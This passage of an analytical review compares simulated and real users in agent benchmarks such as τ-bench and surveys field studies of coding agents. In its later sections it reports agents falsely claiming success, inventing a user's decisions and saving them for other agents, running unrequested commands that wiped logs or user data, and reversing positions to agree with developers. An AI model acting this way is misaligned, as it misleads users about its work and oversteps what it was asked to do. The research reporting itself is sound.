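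The counts fit this example. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also used a larger share of their words early. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32%.

Simulators also differed from people on clarification, though not all in the same direction. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate. UserLM, which was trained on the human side of ChatGPT conversations, hardly ever sounded unsure and used words such as "definitely" in 10.6% of its turns, compared with 1.0% for people.

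In an airline example from the study, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The participant became terse and repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the doubtful one anyway. The figures on reactions to error are less solid than this example, because a program counted phrases such as "instead" or "on second thought" in all the user's turns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. By that count, GPT-4o changed its approach more than twice as often as people did (19.1% of turns against 8.4%), but on the 50-task subset GPT-5-mini did so less often than people (8% against 12%).

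Every comparison of this sort has found simulated users more polite than people. In the other main study, Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39.2% of simulated customers' turns and 19.9% of human customers' turns. Wang, Geng and colleagues collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people planned trips, meals, gifts or lessons with a chatbot, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. They classed the simulated user's language as polite in 99.8% of conversations and the human's in 4.7%. Simulated users also promised to follow the chatbot's advice in 95.6% of conversations, and people in 13.6%.

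Long-windedness is less universal among simulated users, and a prompt can evidently control it. In the planning study, simulated users wrote about 178 tokens per turn and people wrote 37. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers averaged 13.4 words per turn, well within the range for the human groups.

### How much easier simulated customers are

The GPT-5.2 agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people (up to 77.8% of the time, against 63.6%). Zhou, Sun and colleagues say such simulators create an "easy mode", which they attribute to simulated customers who volunteer information, tolerate mistakes and never lose patience. That is plausible, but they didn't vary these habits one at a time, and the gap may also arise because simulators follow the task instructions more faithfully than people do.

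Success rates were lower with all four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people. The researchers attributed this to the models following instructions poorly, not to realism. A simulator can lower an agent's score by behaving like a difficult customer or by simulating a customer poorly, and the success rate alone doesn't show which happened.

An average can also hide errors that cancel, if a simulator makes some tasks too easy and others too hard. Calibration error catches this by comparing success rates within groups of tasks of similar difficulty:

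calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|

n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates in that group with simulated and real users. If the simulated success rate is 10 points too high on half the tasks and 10 points too low on the other half, the average error is zero but the calibration error is 10 points.

In the larger study, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst, at 33.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error was 8.1 points, the same as when one group of people was compared with another, though its overall index was only 60.3. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index but an error of 11.9 points.

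Chance alone could produce the human figure, even if the groups of people didn't really differ. Suppose the 165 tasks fell into five equal groups of 33, and two sets of people both had a true success rate of 60% in one of them. Their measured rates would still differ by about 10 points on average. Calibration error takes absolute values, so positive and negative differences don't cancel. A figure near 8 is therefore about as good as any simulator could get in a study of this size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a few others may be better calibrated than they look.

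### When the customer and the program disagree

Simulated users may also rate the agent, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues had language models answer the participants' survey about the same sessions. GPT-5.1, the model they examined most closely, averaged 1.11 points higher than the participants on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human. Its ratings were also 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again, but slightly lower on whether the agent had completed the task.

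The planning study found a similar inflation when simulated users rated their own conversations. They rated the practical usefulness of the chatbot's answers at 1.997 out of 2, while people rated the answers they received at 1.573. Outside annotators rated the simulated conversations at 1.820, so the model's inflated ratings explain at least part of the gap.

The τ-bench scoring program's results differed even more from participants' judgments. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the sessions that the program had scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had scored as successes. They were therefore about as likely to judge the agent successful when the program recorded a failure as when it recorded a success.

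When the customer and the program disagree, either can be wrong. A customer can't see the database, so if the agent sends a refund to the wrong card and says it is on its way, the customer will probably call that a success. A real customer would later find the error on a bank statement, but a study participant has no statement to check. A customer can also dislike a correct result. The program gave full marks to 81% of the sessions in which people answered that company policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly. In other cases the answer key is wrong. The 70.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the program makes mistakes, but it does show that a τ-bench score can't be used as a measure of customer satisfaction.

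### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first measured how much the choice of simulator matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

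That is a difference of nearly nine points with no change to the agent. A company that tested last year's agent with one simulator and this year's with another could easily mistake that difference for progress. Sonnet 4.5 may be more capable in the customer's role, or it may have seen the benchmark in training, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

For the tests with people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, and recruited about 40 people for most groups. In the United States, they compared White participants who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

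| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The difference was nearly 19 points among people aged 55 and over, although the AAVE group in that age range had only 22 members. Differences between countries were not significant.

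It isn't clear what causes the dialect gap. Race and dialect overlapped among the recruited participants, so their effects can't be separated. The two groups' messages were nearly equal in length (12.6 and 12.4 words) and politeness. The clearest difference is in how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item or payment method, which happened in 39.0% of sessions with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of sessions with speakers of Standard American English.

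The findings on success rate and calibration error overlap, although the researchers treat them as separate. They compared every group with the same simulated sessions, which had an average success rate of 50%. Calibration error can hardly be smaller than the difference between the averages, so about half of the 20.3 points for AAVE speakers comes from their lower success rate. The practical problem is still serious, because the success rate with a single simulated customer was close to the real average for one group of Americans and more than ten points too high for another.

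### Does simulation make hard tasks look too hard?

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately difficult ones. The agent never completed the three hardest tasks with the simulated customer, but it succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with people in the United States. On the three tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in 39.0% of attempts with people.

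The way they selected the tasks accounts for part of this. They ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer, sorted the tasks by the number of successes, and took three from each level. They then used the same five runs to calculate the simulated success rate. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs with probability 0.8⁵, or about a third, and the task will enter the hardest group with a recorded rate of 0%. A new set of runs on that task will probably look better, whether a person or the simulator plays the customer. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones.

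Its size depends on how the true success rates are spread. If they are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with k successes in five runs have an average true rate of (k + 1)/7.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded success rate | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected rate if the same simulator runs again | 14% | 29% | 43% | 57% | 71% | 86% |

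So a simulator that matched people perfectly would still seem to underestimate the agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks and overestimate it by 14 on the easiest. Its calibration error would be about 8.6 points. The real retail tasks were easier than assumed here, with an average success rate of 68%. With the same spread around that average, the expected rate for the hardest group rises to about 19%.

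Regression to the mean could therefore account for roughly half of the 30.8 points. The other half may be a real difference between people and simulators, but the evidence for it comes from three tasks. Regression would explain little of the overestimate on moderately difficult tasks, because it would barely change a recorded 60%. That overestimate either has another cause or is due to chance, since it also comes from three tasks.

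The results for speakers of Standard American English fit the regression account well. Their average success rate was within a point of the simulated rate, but the calibration error was 11.7 points, and task selection alone could have produced most of that error.

In a side experiment, the researchers told the simulated customer to use fewer polite phrases and ran the 18 tasks again. Eleven tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which the researchers take as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt. But if success rates are evenly spread, repeating the original runs with the same prompt should also move about 11 tasks.

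Researchers can easily remedy this by choosing tasks from one set of simulated runs and measuring the simulated success rate on a fresh set. They can also run each task more times. Yao and colleagues ran every retail task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to look for faulty ones, and a task with a true success rate of 20% has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of failing 40 times in a row. Zhou, Sun and colleagues largely avoided the problem by basing each task's difficulty on the average across all their simulators.

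The two studies disagree less than they seem to once regression is taken into account. Most simulators in the larger study overestimated agents' success, by up to 14 points. In the smaller study, the simulated customer overestimated it by about 5 points for the United States as a whole (50.0% against 45.2%), and nearly all of the difference came from AAVE speakers. The studies used different agents, simulators and mixes of tasks, so there is no reason to expect the same gap in both. Only the claim about the hardest tasks goes in the opposite direction, and it has the weakest support.

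### Who gets the blame

Developers often read an agent's failed sessions to decide what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues traced by hand 45 failures with simulated users and 45 with human users, matched for difficulty, and the two sets would lead developers to fix different things.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| User alone | 40.0% | 62.2% |
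| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A team that read only the simulated failures would blame the agent alone for 22 of the 45 and might focus on how the agent calls its tools. With people, the agent alone was responsible for 11 failures. The customer was at fault in most of the others, which better tool calls won't fix. The agent could still prevent some of those failures by repeating the request back before acting, or by asking at the end whether anything is left to do.

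The direction of the difference is fairly certain, but with 45 sessions on each side, the true gap in failures caused by the agent alone could be anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points. Deciding who caused a failure is also partly a matter of opinion. Yao and colleagues, for instance, attributed only a tenth of the failed retail sessions they read to the simulated customer's side.

The human sessions also don't prove that the agent made fewer mistakes of its own. If a customer forgets the second half of a request, the session never reaches the step where the agent might have gone wrong. Fixing the failures caused by users could reveal more of the agent's own errors.

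### Customers who object and customers who leave

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) complicates the impression so far that simulated customers are too agreeable. Huang took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, and found replies in which the assistant clearly disputed or endorsed a view the user had stated. Simulators received the conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then labelled the real and simulated messages for pushback.

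| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after the assistant disagreed | Pushback after it agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users objected more than twice as often when the assistant had disagreed with them. Luna, the main simulator in the study, objected equally often whether or not the assistant had disagreed. The other simulators reacted to disagreement, although the results for the Claude models come from only 200 conversations. All except Haiku objected more than people did. These rates leave out real users who stopped replying, which is another way to respond to an unwelcome answer.

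Luna's replies depended on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a view that a language model judged to be false, Luna objected 58.1% of the time and real users 12.2%. When Luna objected, it was disputing the view it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees the object cross the event horizon. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna explained what was wrong with it.

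Suppose a customer wrongly believes that an opened item can be returned for a full refund, and the agent agrees. Most people would accept that answer, but a simulator like Luna might correct both the customer's belief and the agent, so the agent's mistake would do no harm in the test. Whether this happens in customer service is unknown, because WildChat contains general conversations. The analysis of right and wrong views was also exploratory, and two language models agreed only moderately on which views were correct.

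Role-play can't reveal much about customers who lose interest, because a participant told to book a flight will not decide to stay at home. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) uses data from customers with their own money at stake, in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents considering a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid. Chen used the same method of continuing real conversations and had a language model place each real and simulated message on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding.

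Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Serious consideration appeared in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked about the price. Chen describes the simulator as almost exact for parents who did pay, but it overstated serious consideration there too, at 46.6% compared with 33.7% in real messages.

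The effect was largest after a sales pitch, when 75.2% of simulated messages and 45.3% of real ones showed consideration. Training an agent on these simulated customers would teach it to pitch too often.

### Telling a simulator to be more difficult

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to address this by changing the prompt. In a test on 50 tasks, they gave GPT-5-mini a persona prompt with instructions to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors.

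| Share of turns, except where noted | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two turns, as a share of all words | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Dashes | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

Politeness and front-loading improved, but expressions of uncertainty rose past the human level, and frustration became rarer even though the prompt had asked for it. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Much of the fall in the index comes from the score for reactions to error, which depends on rare behaviour, and 50 tasks is a small sample for measuring calibration. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sensibly conclude only that prompting isn't a simple fix.

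Seshadri and colleagues also got mixed results. Asking the simulated customer to be less polite lowered the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4. Giving the customer a typical name and a home city improved calibration for India by 7.9 points but worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. However, after each change they re-sorted the tasks into levels using five new runs, so chance could have produced shifts of this size.

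Huang showed Luna real users' replies from similar conversations. This brought the amount of pushback closer to the human level, but the amount still didn't depend on whether the assistant had disagreed. It worked better to tell Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown, mainly because Luna then corrected the user's own views less often.

Chen's new prompt, which allowed the simulated parent to be uninterested, curt or impatient, may have worked better than Chen believes. The average error over all conversations fell from 0.24 of a step on the five-step scale to 0.04. However, the simulated parents were still slightly too keen, by 0.10, where the real parents never paid, and were now too reluctant, by 0.19, where the real parents did pay. Chen concludes that the model had learned to act uninterested but could not identify which parents really were.

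No simulator could fully determine that, though. A parent's next message depends on private facts, such as a tight budget or a child who has just met someone, that may not have come up in the conversation. Even if a simulator reproduced the right mix of replies for every conversation so far, its replies would still seem too keen beside the parents who later refused and too reluctant beside those who later paid, because Chen sorted the parents by what happened afterwards. The new prompt produced this pattern. The original simulator's replies were too keen in both groups, which is stronger evidence of a fault.

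### Faults in the tasks

Both main studies use tasks from τ-bench, some of which are faulty. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every airline and retail task in *SABER* and found wrong answer keys and vague instructions. One airline key required the agent to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. They estimate that such errors limited agents to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. The highest attainable score across all 165 tasks would then be about 85%, not far above the 77.8% that the agent reached with the most favourable simulators. The Princeton HAL leaderboard for agents lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems.

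Some tasks have the opposite fault. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones, or about 26 of the 165 tasks, because the correct outcome for these is to leave the database unchanged. On these tasks, a session may count as successful even if the customer explains everything badly, which hides differences between people and simulators.

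Zhou, Sun and colleagues argue that such faults matter less for their comparison because people and simulators faced the same tasks. This is true of a wrong answer key that nobody could satisfy, but less so of vague instructions, which Cuadron and colleagues found in 31 airline tasks and 53 retail ones. In one task, the customer has to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the key accepts only one of them. People may well divide between the two cards, while a simulator may choose the same one nearly every time. The agent's success rate would then differ between people and the simulator even if they were equally patient and polite.

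Correcting the tasks can change which agent looks better. Cuadron and colleagues tested three with the same simulated customer before and after their corrections.

| Success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, original | 45.3% | 51.3% | 49.3% |
| Airline, corrected | 78.9% | 72.1% | 58.5% |
| Retail, original | 77.1% | 73.3% | 64.3% |
| Retail, corrected | 81.4% | 82.3% | 66.9% |

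GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 swapped ranks in both kinds of task. The gaps between them could be due to chance, but GPT-5's rise of more than 33 points on airline tasks is too large for that.

Neither study with people shows which of these agents customers would do better with, because each used only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that five simulators ranked in roughly the same order by how closely they resembled people, but the people in that comparison had all talked to GPT-5.2. If customers behave differently with an agent that asks more questions or makes different mistakes, a simulator that resembles them closely with one agent may do so less well with another.

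## What observing real developers shows about coding agents

The role-players in the τ-bench studies knew little beyond their instruction sheets. Developers who use an agent on their own project know more about the project than they could write down, and they have to maintain whatever the agent produces.

### Nineteen developers and their open issues

Kumar and colleagues recorded 269 prompts from 19 developers, who used the Cursor code editor's agent to work on 33 bugs, feature requests and similar issues. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The developers dropped four issues for outside reasons, such as doubting that the reported problem was real. They were satisfied with the fixes for 16 of the other 29 issues (55%), although six of those fixes still needed tests or configuration outside the session. Nobody had to submit a fix, so the 55% measures the developers' satisfaction, not whether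 the projects accepted the code.

Some developers pasted in the whole issue and asked the agent to solve it. Others divided the issue into steps and moved on only when they were happy with the current one. The first approach succeeded on 38% of issues and the second on 83%. Kumar and colleagues don't give the counts, but 6 of 16 and 10 of 12 would fit.

The gap is large, but the developers chose their own approach. Someone who can divide an issue into steps probably already has a good idea of the solution, which would make the step-by-step approach look better than it is. But one developer reported handing over whole issues only when they were self-contained. If others did the same, the step-by-step group had the harder issues, and the approach's true advantage is larger than the observed gap.

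Developers succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues for which they wrote some code themselves, compared with 5 of the other 15. This finding has a similar problem. Writing code may have helped, but people are also more likely to finish by hand when only a few lines are missing.

### Knowledge that arrives as feedback

Kumar and colleagues distinguish information that anyone could find in the issue or the error messages from expert knowledge, such as a project's habit of setting no upper limit on a software version. Developers gave expert knowledge in 49% of prompts asking for new code and 65% of prompts asking the agent to revise its code. Among the 12 developers in managerial roles, the figures were 45% and 75%.

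Developers often mention a convention only after seeing code that breaks it, which is the opposite of front-loading. The overall gap is less certain than the one for managers, because with only about 65 to 70 prompts of each kind, a 16-point difference could just possibly be due to chance. It is still plausible, since nobody can list every convention of a large project before starting work.

Some of what developers knew never reached the agent. When a set of tests was taking a long time, one developer could tell from experience that they were failing, but didn't tell the agent and worked on the issue by hand until the agent detected the failure. Another developer became sceptical when the agent's explanation of the code contradicted what a maintainer had written in the discussion of the issue.

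Expertise still seems to matter with newer agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work the agent did per instruction.

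### Changes nobody asked for

About half of the prompts in the study by Kumar and colleagues didn't ask for a code change. The agent changed the code anyway after 38% of these prompts, roughly 50 times in 33 issues. Sometimes this was welcome, and one developer said the agent had anticipated what they wanted. Another had to reject the change and write a second prompt asking for only what they had originally requested.

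Unrequested commands could do more harm than proposed code changes, because developers could undo those changes in the editor but not the effects of a command. While one developer was reading a test log, the agent ran new tests and the log disappeared. Another gave up on an issue after a long series of commands damaged the project's setup.

Developers rejected only 10% of the agent's code changes, but 52% of their requests for code were to revise code it had already written. Counting only rejections would therefore miss most of their dissatisfaction.

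Objecting didn't always help either, because the agent tended to agree with whatever the developer had said last, even when this contradicted its own earlier explanation. One developer said that the agent would revert a change when told it was wrong, which reduced their confidence in the agent. Another avoided this by asking whether a change might have bad consequences instead of saying that it did, and found unnecessary checks in the code that they hadn't known about.

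All 19 developers and the researchers worked for Microsoft, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the company was promoting AI products. Only three developers had used Cursor before, so the frequencies mostly describe people learning a new tool with a model from 2024. Some of the friction might have disappeared with practice.

### Solving a task without understanding it

Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues studied 20 students working on assigned tasks rather than their own projects. All of them used GitHub Copilot at least once a week, and none had used an agent before. They worked with Copilot and OpenHands, an open-source agent, in random order. The tasks were fixing a bug in an existing project, adding a feature to one, or collecting data from the web and analysing it. The researchers chose problems that existing agents had not solved alone, so the students probably contributed to their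 60% success rate with OpenHands.

When they succeeded, students spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot. The Copilot figure covers the whole task, but the agent figure counts only the time students spent reading results or writing messages. With the agent's working time included, the average was 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore saved time only for students who had something else to do while it worked, and one student complained of just sitting there.

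The agent took over some tedious work. With Copilot, students had to install the right software before they could run anything, which took one of them about eight minutes, but they rarely had to mention installation to the agent.

Students solved more tasks with the agent but were not significantly more satisfied with it. Eleven of the 20 said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One explained that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. Users don't get that help when an agent fixes its own errors out of sight.

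A newer study, *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), measured developers' understanding directly. In March 2026, the researchers observed ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, which by then had an agent mode, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to add features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines. The developers had up to two and a quarter hours for six tasks, with 136 tests in total, and had to pass each task's tests before starting the next. Afterwards they explained what they had done and how the code worked. Three language models graded the explanations for the first two tasks against the code each developer had produced.

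One developer passed 112 tests, the number in the first four tasks, but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and said, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." Another passed 31 tests, too few to finish the second task, but scored 10 for understanding. The other eight were above the group's median on both performance and understanding, or on neither.

A developer using a 2026 agent can build something substantial without knowing how it works, but one case in ten isn't enough to show how common this is. The developer also had no reason to care about the code after the session, and someone who had to maintain it might have read more of it.

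### Code that developers keep

Logs can show what happens on people's own projects. Baumann and colleagues released SWE-chat in April 2026 and had tripled its size by September.

| SWE-chat | April 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | About 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Code repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Share of sessions with Claude Code | 85% | 68.8% |
| Share of agents' code that developers kept | 44.3% | 59.4% |

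Code counts as kept if it appears in a commit, a saved version of the project. The September figure combines old and new sessions. If both contributed code in equal proportion, developers kept about 67% of the code from the new sessions.

The rise may reflect better agents, a change in the mix of projects and agents, or less careful developers. Sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code grew from under 20% to over 50% of the total during 2026. Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in those sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they also wrote some of the code. Because that difference is only nine points, the shift alone could explain at most about three points of the rise.

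Developers deleted most of the code that didn't survive, about 30% of everything the agents wrote. In 92 of 100 deletions checked, the code did not reappear in any form, so developers were not simply moving it elsewhere.

Developers interrupted Claude Code or pushed back in 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Not every case of pushback is an agent failure, because the label also covers developers changing their minds, such as telling the agent to forget one approach and try another. A small language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases.

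### Seven forms of breakdown

Tang and colleagues used a stricter definition. They combined 5,785 sessions from the first release of SWE-chat with 14,789 from another logging tool, SpecStory. They used a language model to identify breakdowns in each session and a second pass to remove any that the conversation didn't support. That left 16,118 breakdowns, of which an estimated 93% were genuine.

| What the agent did | Example | All | In code editors | On the command line |
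|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | Turned a small database change into a full migration | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | Confirmed that a feature was complete just before it crashed | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | Added a test that expected the wrong year | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
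| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed outdated settings for errors in current files | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | Changed a presentation's shape when asked why one slide was landscape | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command | Used syntax that the command line didn't support | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a breakdown can take several forms at once. Developers use different agents and do different tasks in editors than in command-line tools, so the interface may explain little of the difference between the last two columns.

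Tang and colleagues attribute almost three-quarters of the cases where the agent broke a constraint to a failure to follow a clear instruction. Asking more questions would not have helped in these cases, because the agent already had the information. Missing information mattered more when the agent misread the developer's wishes, and 44% of those cases involved a vague or incomplete request.

Most breakdowns (90.5%) only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, an agent that was supposed to set up passwordless login repeatedly changed the system that stored user accounts, and the developer reported that existing user data was lost.

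Tang and colleagues found that 91.5% of visible resolutions came only after the developer pushed back, while the agent corrected itself in only 3.0%. This is much weaker evidence than it seems that agents rarely correct themselves, because the data exclude mistakes the agent fixes before anyone complains. Resolutions were visible in only 9.3% of cases, but the others may have been solved too, since people are more likely to report that something is broken than to confirm that it works.

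The two analyses differ widely on how often things go wrong. Baumann and colleagues found pushback on nearly half of prompts, while Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 breakdowns per developer message on the command line, or about one per twenty messages. One breakdown can include several objections, and Tang and colleagues' stricter method excludes changes of mind and doubtful cases. Neither figure is a natural failure rate that we should expect a simulated developer to match.

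### What observers and logs miss

People may work more carefully than usual when they know a researcher is watching. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers followed the agent's work live after 84% of prompts, but they were on a call with a researcher and had little else to do. Developers have less opportunity to follow the agent's work live in ordinary sessions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026 and found that users sent few messages, each starting a long run of independent work by the agent. Their totals come to about 59 language model calls per session.

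Qiao and colleagues note that an open window in a screen recording doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. A one-hour study will also miss any fault that appears a month later, when somebody tries to change the code.

Tang and colleagues relied on developer pushback to count breakdowns, so they filtered out roughly 2,060 possible breakdowns in which the agent did something unrequested but the developer didn't object. That is more than the roughly 1,640 cases of doing too much that they counted. Many of the discarded cases were probably harmless or even welcome, but others may have been changes that the developer never saw.

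Developers won't push back against failures they don't notice, and some failures, such as security vulnerabilities, are hard to see. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. Commits introduced 0.47 possible vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. A third of the warnings came from one rule about automated build settings, so the figures don't translate directly into serious security holes.

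False claims of success can go unnoticed in the same way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce Docent Team, 2026) used a language model to compare agents' claims with the evidence in the session, whether or not the user had objected. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions it examined. That figure covers only blatant or consequential cases, so ordinary exaggeration must be more common. In one of the severe cases, the agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user discovered this only after wondering why no questions had appeared.

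The logs also leave out some of the worst sessions, because SWE-chat never receives a session if the developer abandons everything the agent did. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. The share of all sessions that are missing for this reason is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that if it were 20% and those sessions all deserved a zero, the average would be 58.6.

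SWE-chat relies on early adopters and contains only public projects. About 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Developers in a bank or hospital may work with older code and stricter rules, and their agents could fail in different ways.

### Which failures have faded

Qiao and colleagues' sessions from March 2026 are the most recent of these direct observations, so the evidence on later agents comes from logs and from tests without users.

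Faulty code has probably become less of a problem. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per developer message fell steadily between February 2025 and April 2026, by about 0.12 in total. Part of this fall may reflect a move from editors to the command line, where breakdowns were less frequent throughout. But the average rates for the two differ by only about 0.08, so even a complete move would not explain the whole fall. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work also made up a shrinking share of breakdowns.

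Broken constraints and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of failures, but they did not necessarily become more common. If total failures halve while one form grows from 20% to 27% of them, that form becomes rarer. The increase in share was statistically significant for broken constraints in both editor and command-line sessions, but for inaccurate reports it was not significant in either type of session alone.

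In SWE-chat, the rate of developer pushback stayed roughly level from January to September 2026, as did the small share of turns in which the agent asked for clarification. Agents could have improved without changing these figures if developers gave them harder work.

Agents also still falsely report success. In *Multi-step SWE* (November 2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, agents failed 65% of steps. In 52% of the failed steps, they reported the step as complete without mentioning any failed check or missing requirement, so about a third of all steps ended with a false report of completion. The rate is probably lower in ordinary work, because the benchmark's tasks were unusually hard and no developer was present to question the reports.

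Disclosure also depends heavily on the agent. Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed a gap in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, but no other model did so in more than 37%. In one failed session, Fable 5.1 ran a checking tool on its code and judged the 11 flagged problems acceptable.

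## Whether the same failures appear in software engineering

Suppose an agent makes bookings without confirmation in tests with simulated travellers. The prediction that developers will have the same trouble with a coding agent assumes that the failure also occurs with real users, and that it occurs in software work as well as travel planning.

Collaborative Gym provides evidence on whether results from simulated users hold for real users, but only for travel planning, writing and data analysis. The studies of developers cover software work but include no simulated users. A simulator could match travellers perfectly without providing any evidence about code that other people have to maintain. Travellers and developers might also have the same problems with agents, while simulated users fail to reveal those problems in both kinds of work.

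The two steps can also affect each other, because the correction for using simulated users depends on the task as well as the simulator. In Collaborative Gym, agents took critical actions without confirmation in 18% of real sessions and 8% of simulated ones, but multiplying a rate from simulated coding sessions by 18/8 could give a wrong estimate for real ones. If the simulated rate was low because little was at stake, the gap might shrink in a coding test where the agent can delete files. If it was low because simulated users seldom make requests that lead to critical actions, the gap might be even larger in coding. Zhou, Sun and colleagues accordingly say that each setting, including coding, needs its own comparison with people.

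### A month with Devin

The closest thing to a direct test is an early 2025 blog post, *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, in which Yijia Shao applied Collaborative Gym's failure categories to a coding agent. Devin, made by Cognition, takes requests through Slack and works in its own computing environment. Shao's group subscribed for a month and used Devin to prepare the Collaborative Gym code for release. The main users were Shao, who was the code's primary developer, and Arjun Inamdar, an undergraduate who had just joined the project.

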